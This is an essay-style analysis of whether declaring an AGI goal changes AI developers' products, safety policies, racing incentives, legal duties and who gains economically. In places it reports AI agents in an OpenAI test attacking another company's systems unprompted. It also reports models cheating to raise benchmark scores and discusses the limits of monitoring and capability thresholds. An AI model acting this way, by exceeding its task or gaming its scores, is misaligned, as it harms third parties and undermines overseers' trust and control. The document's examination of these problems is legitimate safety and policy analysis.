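The maze experiment illustrates the danger of a bad measure of progress. Its robots couldn't reason that a path leading away from the exit might eventually reach it, whereas a laboratory aiming at AGI can still fund work that looks unrelated. OpenAI's temporary withdrawal from robotics is an example of the danger, because Zaremba judged robotics partly by how fast it was progressing. But OpenAI could return to it later, and other companies kept working on it in the meantime. The maze is therefore a better argument against a whole field adopting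 the same measure of progress than against one laboratory adopting AGI as its goal.

### Which differences survive

Developers that aim at AGI and developers that don't both sell general models, coding tools and agents because customers want them. Most differences between their products come from who pays for them. The size of a model depends more on the developer's budget and its customers' computers than on the developer's opinion of AGI.

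An explicit AGI goal seems to matter more for work that has no customer yet. It can lead a laboratory to drop a project that no longer looks like a route to AGI, or to automate research further than cost savings would justify. It can also lead a start-up to put off making anything to sell. Competition may partly explain the extra automation, since Microsoft is also pursuing self-improving AI. The evidence for the other two effects comes from a few companies, but the goal explains them better than money or competition does.

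Comparing only developers with equal budgets could also hide part of the goal's effect, because the goal may be one reason some of them have so much money. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within months of its launch, when it had no product and only about ten employees. The reputation of its co-founder Ilya Sutskever must have helped, but investors are unlikely to have invested that much in a company planning a narrow product such as a transcription service. If a declared goal of superintelligence brings in money on this scale, it changes what a developer can afford to build, even if a developer with the same money and no such goal would have built the same thing.

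## Does an explicit AGI goal change how risks are handled?

People who think a declared AGI goal affects safety disagree about whether it helps or harms. Some think a developer who expects to build AGI will prepare for severe risks early, while one who only wants to sell useful software will ignore them until something goes wrong. Others think the goal starts a race between developers and gives them an excuse to release systems without saying what they are for. Both could be right, since a developer could start preparing before anyone else and then cut the preparations short because a rival was close behind.

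### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 charter is an example of early preparation. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close first and help it instead. If the runner-up joins the leader, the leader can spend more time on safety without losing its place. A company with no AGI goal would have had no reason to make this promise.

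OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published five years later, still cited the promise as one of three ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The other two were a cap on shareholders' returns and a governing nonprofit that could override for-profit interests.

But the promise leaves almost everything to OpenAI's judgment, including whether a rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close enough to AGI. The promise also does little if there are more than two serious competitors. Google DeepMind and xAI, for example, could keep racing against OpenAI and Anthropic even if those two joined forces.

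OpenAI had at least a plausible occasion in 2026 to act on its charter's commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race, and Anthropic has always presented itself as the safety-conscious developer. OpenAI didn't offer to step aside. It could say that Anthropic wasn't clearly ahead, or that OpenAI had reached AGI first, as Brockman believes. Outsiders couldn't easily refute either claim.

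The principles that Altman published in April 2026 don't repeat the promise in OpenAI's charter to step aside for a safer project. They say that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. This may go too far, because the charter is still on OpenAI's website with the promise included. But OpenAI has dropped some of the commitments that came with its AGI goal. It gave up the cap on returns when it restructured in 2025, and it had already shortened its official mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version kept the aim of AGI that benefits everyone but no longer mentioned safety.

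### Early safety teams

Developers with an AGI goal started work on control unusually early. In 2016, Dario Amodei, then at Google, and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described how a learning system might cheat on its objective or cause damage while pursuing it. A year later, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people choose the better of two short clips about 900 times, though no product needed the technique at the time.

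It later became a standard way to make chatbots follow instructions. The research made language models easier to control, but it also made them much easier to sell, and ChatGPT's success intensified the competition that safety researchers were worried about.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) now doubts that developers could have gained much from slowing down even in 2023. He says that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, early preparation is less useful than it sounds, and it matters more whether a developer is still willing to spend time on safety once its models become dangerous.

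OpenAI's record on this is mixed. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which was meant to work out how to control systems smarter than people. It disbanded the team less than a year later, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### Comparing safety policies

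Anthropic published the first detailed frontier safety policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months. These policies consist mainly of conditional commitments. If a model reaches a specified dangerous capability, such as giving serious help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before it continues. No law required these policies, so they are good evidence that at least some companies with an AGI goal plan for severe risks.

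To find out whether the goal explains the planning, we need to compare these developers with ones that reject it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies. Mistral, whose chief executive dismisses AGI, came last. The other eight aim at AGI, superintelligence or something similar. The table shows the companies' overall scores alongside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). An A is worth 4.0.

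| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Current harms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D− |
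| Mistral | Not rated | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

Mistral, the one company that rejects AGI as a goal, scored low, which fits the idea that developers with an AGI goal prepare better. But DeepSeek calls AGI its ultimate goal and scored only 0.14 points higher than Mistral, while trailing Anthropic by more than 15 times that amount. An AGI goal therefore isn't enough to make a company careful, and Mistral alone is too small a sample to show how developers without that goal handle risks.

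The index also favours companies that talk about AGI. One indicator is whether "companies developing AGI" have a credible strategy for existential risks, and companies also get credit for endorsing the institute's own call to prohibit superintelligence. But this doesn't explain all of Mistral's low score, because Mistral also failed the section on current harms, which includes results on safety benchmarks.

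The index has other limits. The institute can't verify most of what companies say, or tell poor safety from poor disclosure. Mistral, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba Cloud didn't answer the survey. The institute also added two indicators and a reviewer between the two editions, so part of DeepSeek's fall may come from the change in method.

Cohere, which also disclaims AGI but isn't in the index, published a safety framework in 2025 that concentrates on the risks its business customers face. Whether a company aims at AGI doesn't predict how transparent it is, either. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), IBM and the business software company Writer submitted reports on their own models, but Anthropic didn't, so the Stanford team wrote one for it.

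A good policy also doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the safety start-up Gray Swan. In one set, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases, while Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Yet Google's larger Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it read. A single safety grade for a company would not show these large differences.

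### Why an AGI goal might start a race

A developer that expects AGI to be enormously valuable has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to build it first. Which reason is stronger depends partly on what happens to the company that comes second.

Suppose two equally good developers are trying to build AGI, and the first to do so safely gains 100. A careful developer has a 5% chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and a hurried one has a 20% chance. If only one hurries, it finishes first 80% of the time. The table shows one developer's expected gain.

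| | Second place is worth 0 | Second place is worth 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 47.5 | 80.8 |
| It hurries and its rival is careful | 64 | 77.3 |
| It is careful and its rival hurries | 19 | 63.8 |
| Both hurry | 40 | 68 |

If second place is worth nothing, each developer does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. So both hurry and end up worse off than if both had been careful. If second place is worth 70, a developer does better by being careful as long as it trusts its rival to be careful too. Without that trust, it should still hurry. Shared, verifiable safety standards could supply that trust.

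An explicit AGI goal is most dangerous if it comes with a belief that whoever builds AGI first takes everything. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the first country to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage, and a developer who agreed with them would have less reason to rush. Altman seems to worry that others won't share this doubt. Euronews quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things".

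Anthropic's strategy depends on competition having the opposite effect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a company's responsible practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He accepts that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

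In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic is encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low, in which case copying them isn't worth the extra speed. He also points out that recruits may praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. This is a fair objection to Amodei's evidence, which is mostly his own experience of hiring.

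Companies with no interest in AGI also rush products to market. Amodei blames the "race to the bottom" on commercial incentives, and those would remain even if every developer removed AGI from its mission statement.

### Safety cases need operating conditions

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. This objection would apply even if only one developer were pursuing AGI. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers already know how to evaluate those.

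Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, explains the problem in more detail in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). She borrows the term "operational design domain" from driverless cars, where it specifies the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. Engineers need a statement of a system's operating conditions before they can work out what could go wrong, how often and how bad it would be. They can then decide what failure rate is acceptable and collect evidence that the system meets it.

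IDx-DR, a medical system that checks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is an example of a bounded device. When US regulators authorised it in 2018, they specified the camera, limited its use to adults with diabetes who hadn't already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and excluded some patients, such as those with persistent loss of vision. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87% of those with the eye disease and 90% of those without it. A clinic that follows the instructions can expect similar results, because its patients will resemble those in the trial.

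Statistics depend on this resemblance. If a system fails with probability p on each case, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers who want to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p need this chance to be at most 5%, which requires roughly

n ≈ 3 / p

tests in a row without a failure. To establish a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 tests. But the result holds only if the tests are a fair sample of how people will use the system.

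A general agent might fail on 1 in 10,000 email tasks and 1 in 50 server-management tasks. If 1% of the test cases involve servers and the rest involve email, the overall failure rate is about 0.03%. If customers then use the agent for servers half the time, the rate rises to about 1%, more than 30 times higher, although the agent hasn't changed. Its developer could test server tasks separately, but customers will keep finding uses that the developer never tested.

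This is a strong argument against treating a general agent like a medical device, but a weaker one against having AGI as a goal, because Mistral and Cohere also sell general-purpose models and have the same problem. A developer that wants AGI can also sell a product with narrow instructions. A hospital could make a safety case for one use of a general model if it could stop the model from doing anything else.

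### Can thresholds and monitoring fill the gap?

Developers of general systems have a partial answer. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several ways to argue that an advanced system is safe. The simplest, that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, doesn't require a list of its uses. If a model is too weak at biology to help anyone make a weapon, it is safe in that respect whether people use it for homework or drug design. Capability thresholds rely on the same idea, since a model below the threshold doesn't need the strictest safeguards.

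Many policy experts also prefer thresholds to arguments about whether a system is AGI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research. The participants recommended watching for specific abilities, such as automating research or working independently for long periods. The Future of Life Institute helped pay for the meeting, but companies that oppose its campaigns use similar thresholds.

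Developers can argue that a model is safe because it is unable to cause serious harm, but this argument fails once models become capable enough. They then need to show that they can detect and stop dangerous behaviour, which is much harder. OpenAI already relies on safeguards for Astra, restricting its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of capability thresholds, with developers showing they have enough safeguards before passing each one. The first would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor their models, which OpenAI says gets harder as models improve. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, along with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that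 perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without appearing to approach the threshold.

The safety index found similar weaknesses in existing policies. Few thresholds are numerical, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's safety advisory group. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. One reviewer objected to relying on methods that examine a model's internal workings for signs of trouble, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

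Thresholds and monitoring are still better than nothing for a system with no defined use, but they cover only the few hazards that developers have thought of in advance. Defined operating conditions, by contrast, limit which hazards can arise.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in early 2026 weakened the case that an AGI goal encourages caution. In February, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards and adopted a weaker commitment that depends partly on what its competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

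The race table would predict this. A company that stops alone may fall behind without making anyone safer, so each company wants its pledge to depend on the others stopping too. But if every pledge has this condition, all the companies can continue while each waits for another to stop.

During a test over the summer, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei wrote that less serious incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worried that a more capable but equally badly aligned group could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

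The incident supports Khlaaf's argument, but it also shows a limit to her solution. OpenAI had given the agents a specific task in what was supposed to be a controlled setting, and they went beyond it. Stated operating conditions protect people only if the system can't go outside them. That is difficult to guarantee for an agent that can find its own ways to reach a goal, whereas an eye scanner can't go beyond its task on its own.

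In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common standards. The pause is some evidence of caution, but any responsible company would probably stop work after its product had attacked somebody, whatever its mission. Carmakers, for example, recall dangerous cars. OpenAI had also released another leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December.

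Anthropic's delay is better evidence because it didn't follow directly from an incident. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he considers the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up at least half of a three-month lead.

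But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the company would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it would have at the old rate. Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing in any case.

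Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* says Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models as a precaution, and will try waiting 14 days before using a more capable new model to help develop its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Such waits address a risk that comes largely from trying to automate AI research, which developers aiming at AGI have the most reason to do.

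Anthropic removed an unconditional pledge in February and then chose to delay in November, so its written policy was a poor guide to what it would do. Its leaders' beliefs about AGI may have been a better guide, but they also had other reasons to look careful, including the prospect of regulation and a stock market debut 11 days before the announcement. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

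Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Altman and Brockman went further in principle, writing that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Suleyman made a similar promise when Microsoft took up superintelligence as a goal. These promises concern the companies' own conduct, but Amodei also argues that regulators should be able to block training or deployment when the risks are unacceptable.

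Karpf had objected in September to letting the industry regulate itself, because companies trying to win a race shouldn't set its speed. Some politicians want to go much further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

The events of 2026 don't show how developers without an AGI goal would have behaved, since none of them had agents as capable as OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Developers with that goal took precautions that required sacrifices. But they also created most of the danger that made those precautions necessary, and they repeatedly cited their rivals' behaviour as a reason not to do more.

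### Narrow tools can be dangerous too

Giving up the goal of AGI wouldn't remove the need for precautions. In 2022, researchers showed that a model built for drug discovery could be used to design toxic compounds. Its narrow purpose didn't prevent misuse, because knowledge of what harms the body helps make medicines safe but can also help make poisons.

A narrow tool can also work badly. Many American hospitals used a system from the software company Epic to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked its performance at their own hospital in 2021 and found that it had missed about two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The system's clear purpose made this failure easy to measure once someone checked.

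General systems do add a further risk. Someone who misuses a drug-discovery model still needs the skill to act on its results, but a capable general agent might help with many of the remaining steps. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting were more worried about AI speeding up dangerous research as a whole than about any single specialised tool.

### What triggers legal duties

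Legislators have mostly ignored developers' declared goals. The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are great enough.

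DeepSeek-V3 shows how little the declared goal matters to this test. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter used and each token of training data. With 37 billion parameters in use and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek's ultimate goal of AGI therefore didn't bring the model under the presumption. Mistral would face the extra duties for any model above the line, whatever its chief executive thinks of AGI.

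The EU considers a system's intended purpose when deciding whether it is high-risk. A company that sells a tool for screening job applicants has more duties than one that sells a tool for recommending films. Intended purpose here means the use for which the company sells the product, regardless of whether the company hopes to build AGI.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and sets stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a computation threshold. These thresholds are easy to apply but, like Aguirre's proposed caps, they weaken as algorithms improve.

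Members of Congress are considering three bills that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of what advanced models can do, with the power to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One of the bills would require the regulator's approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Under any of the three, a company couldn't avoid evaluation by saying it only aimed to build an office assistant.

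A company's structure can give its declared mission some legal force. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit, so they have more legal room to delay a profitable model for safety reasons. But generally only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, and few are likely to object if a company puts profit ahead of the public benefit.

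## Who gains from the pursuit of AGI?

Investors, chip makers and people who use chatbots for free have already gained from the pursuit of AGI, although people still disagree about whether AGI exists. Other gains, such as an economy that can grow without human labour, would come only from achieving it. Those who gain from the pursuit may not be those who gain from the achievement. For example, a programmer might benefit from today's coding assistants but be worse off once a machine can do her whole job.

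### Revenue, chips and users

Some figures for current gains are more reliable than others. Anthropic released accounts around its stock market debut in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from people who know what it told investors.

| Measure | Latest figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company statement |
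| OpenAI's revenue, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | Unnamed source |
| Nvidia's revenue, quarter to July 26, 2026 | $96.2 billion | Company statement |
| Paying ChatGPT customers | About 100 million | Press report of an investor presentation |
| US firms using AI | 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier | Official statistics (Census Bureau) |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | 40%, up from 27% a year earlier | Consultancy survey |

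Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in one quarter, according to company figures in Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports similar growth at OpenAI, but notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. OpenAI's growth then seems to have stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that its annualized revenue was unchanged from two months earlier.

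OpenAI also had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic lost $567 million, about 3% of its revenue. OpenAI's investors are in effect paying for part of what its customers receive.

Nvidia earned more than three times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, though the quarters don't match exactly and Nvidia has many other customers. Anthropic spent about $14 billion, or 42% of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, so a large share of what its customers pay goes to its suppliers.

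Anthropic's owners have gained a great deal, at least on paper. The company sold shares at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites a Reuters estimate that each of the seven co-founders held close to $20 billion, and another estimate that around 2,800 employees could hold at least $1 million each before tax.

Firms that buy AI have seen less benefit. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before, even though many more large firms were scaling up agents.

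### How much of the value do developers keep?

Users can gain in ways that don't appear in any company's accounts. One such gain is consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. Someone who would pay up to $50 a month for ChatGPT but pays $20 has a surplus of $30.

According to PYMNTS, 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it. That implies nearly 1.2 billion users, including almost 1.1 billion who pay nothing. If the free users valued the service at $5 a month on average, their surplus would be about $65 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue. *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson, 2025) estimates the surplus in the United States at $97 billion for 2024, based on asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month.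 People may misjudge such amounts, and the estimate leaves out anyone AI has harmed.

NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in the American nonfarm business sector had kept about 2.2% of the total surplus from earlier technologies since the Second World War, with the rest going to everyone else. Their share started at about 7% and shrank over time. If an innovation yields the same benefit every year and the innovator's 7% share shrinks by a fifth each year, the innovator gets about 2.2% of the total at a discount rate of 9%.

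Nordhaus compared this estimate with share prices in the dot-com boom. The value of "new economy" firms rose by roughly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. In his example, that rise would make sense if the firms could keep 90% of the surplus they created, about 40 times the historical share.

The same test applies to Anthropic. If its $1.5 trillion valuation reflects the profits it will keep, and those profits are 2.2% of the value it creates, it must create about $68 trillion of value, more than half of the world's annual output. If it keeps 20%, $7.5 trillion is enough. Its investors must therefore expect Anthropic to create enormous benefits for other people, to keep an unusually large share of the value it creates, or some of both.

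There is good reason to expect developers to keep a small share, because rivals tend to catch up with a leading model within months and companies such as DeepSeek let anyone download their models. OpenAI has also cut the prices of its cheaper models. But training a leading model costs so much that few companies can compete, and Nordhaus's figure is an average across many industries with lower barriers to entry. The figure also covers only the innovators' share, so some of the rest could go to chip makers instead of users.

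Nordhaus's figure is a reasonable first guess for today's models but a worse one for AGI, especially if only one company had it. That company could charge almost as much as the wages of the workers its AGI replaced, so much of its revenue would be income those workers had lost.

### What has happened to workers?

Some of the most detailed evidence on American workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. The paper used records from the payroll company ADP to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. It found that employment had fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development, while older workers in the same jobs had fared much better. In August 2026 the three reported that there was still no widespread displacement, but that employment of young people in the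 most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

The 19% is a gap relative to their peers, not the share of them who lost their jobs. If employment among their peers had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 11%. Employers could produce such a gap just by hiring fewer graduates.

Critics doubt that AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic started to cut back. The Stanford economists responded by comparing workers within the same firm at the same time, so a slowdown that affected everyone at a firm equally can't explain their result. But a slowdown could still explain part of it if struggling firms stop hiring junior programmers first.

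By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. But its data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks reliably, so it can't rule out larger effects since then.

Even if AI caused the American gap, the goal of AGI may not be the reason, because a company that only wanted to sell the best coding assistant would put the same pressure on junior programmers.

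### Does talk of AGI bring in money?

In *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of AGI helps companies win investment and government support. OpenAI's terms for early investors are good evidence for this. The company told them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", partly because nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. They still invested billions. An ordinary software company could hardly have raised money with that warning.

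Start-up valuations offer a rough comparison between companies that pursue AGI and those that don't. Safe Superintelligence reportedly reached a valuation of $32 billion in April 2025 without a product. Five months later, investors valued Mistral, which rejects AGI and had paying customers, at about $14 billion. But Thinking Machines Lab, which also had no product and didn't make AGI its stated mission, raised money at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025. Its founder, Mira Murati, had been OpenAI's chief technology officer. So investors were paying at least partly for famous founders.

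It is even harder to tell whether the goal attracts recruits. Meta created its Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million to join, which suggests that the goal alone was not enough to recruit them.

The goal has probably helped more in politics. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Two months later, Altman joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, and spoke of building AGI in the United States. Still, governments want national AI companies whether or not those companies promise AGI. Mistral, for example, has had strong support from the French president.

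A sceptic could reply that AI companies now have enough revenue to attract investors without talk of AGI. Anthropic mostly avoids the term and still raised more than any previous company in an initial public offering. Its investors also seem to have paid attention to its accounts. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought in early October that the company could be worth up to $2 trillion, but lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances.

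Current revenue justifies only part of the valuation, however. Four quarters like Anthropic's latest would bring in about $68 billion, so investors paid about 22 times a year's sales. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the company has committed some $900 billion to computing power and data centres, about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic also raised $26 billion privately from companies including Nvidia, Google and Amazon. These companies sell it chips or computing power, so some of their money will come back to them as sales.

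The promise of AGI probably mattered most when developers had little to sell. Investors now need to believe that revenue will grow many times over, and they could believe that without believing in AGI. Erdil and Barnett's forecast of broad automation, for example, would give them enough reason to expect such growth.

### Wages in a world with AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out who would gain if AGI arrived. He is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He defines AGI as knowing how to use a finite amount of computing power to do all economically valuable work. This includes physical work, which computers would do by controlling machines.

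Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality and the arts, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. In his model, computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may remain exclusively human because automating it isn't worth the compute.

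Someone who competes with computers then earns what it would cost to replace them:

W = A × CEU

A is the value of the output from one extra unit of compute, and CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the amount of compute needed to do the person's work. If their skill allows several kinds of work, CEU is the amount for the kind that needs the most compute. People whose supplementary work nobody automates earn less than A × CEU, because otherwise employers would automate it.

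Suppose an extra unit of compute produces 20 cents of output, and replacing an hour of a worker's labour would take 100 units. The wage is then $20 an hour. If the worker asked for $25, the employer could buy the compute for $20 instead. If the employer offered only $15, a competitor could offer more and still save money. The table shows an economy with 1,000 such workers.

| Units of compute available per hour, excluding workers | Output per hour | Total wages per hour | Workers' share of output |
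|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| 900,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | 10% |
| 9,900,000 | $2,000,000 | $20,000 | 1% |

Output grows 50-fold and wages stay the same, so all the extra income goes to whoever owns the computers. A worker who also owned shares in a data centre could become much richer from those shares.

Restrepo also concludes that workers' total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they could earn more that way, they would already be doing so in a competitive economy. Some workers could still lose heavily while others gain. The comparison is also with an economy that uses no compute at all.

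*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that, for a given amount of capital and labour, automation first raises wages and then lowers them. When machines do some tasks cheaply, the tasks that still need people become more valuable, but fewer of those tasks remain as automation spreads. Workers could therefore gain from AI that does half of all jobs and lose from AI that does every job. In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partly automated economy to full automation.

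Restrepo's wage result depends on several other assumptions:

- Compute keeps growing without limit. Thompson and colleagues point out that chips are no longer improving as fast as they once did.
- Markets are competitive, and workers receive the value of what they add. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI companies could gain enough political power to change this.
- Compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. If data centres also competed with people for land and electricity, a $20 wage might buy much less. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AGI to help increase the supply of both.
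- Computers can do everything at an affordable cost. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical work may need so much compute that people keep doing it for a long time, and workers would then keep a larger share of income.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) raises a different objection, that the bottleneck is checking what AI systems produce. If people must do the checking and accept liability for mistakes, the economy would still need them. This describes AI today well. But Restrepo assumes that AGI needs no human guidance, so the objection is that AGI as he defines it may not arrive.

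Workers would also care how quickly the change happened. If compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and people have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and developers are waiting for better algorithms, a breakthrough could suddenly automate a group's last remaining task and lower its wages.

### The clause that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a contract that treated the gains from pursuing AGI differently from the gains from reaching it. Under one clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI. Investors could therefore profit before then, but OpenAI's nonprofit would decide what happened to AGI itself.

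Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that a 2023 agreement set a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would meet it by developing systems able to generate about $100 billion, the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft.

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but using it as the test largely defeats the purpose of the clause, because Microsoft could lose its rights only when OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay early investors in full. The test also has little to do with OpenAI's own definition of AGI. A system that outperformed people at most work might fail if rivals quickly copied it and drove prices down, while a very profitable advertising system might pass.

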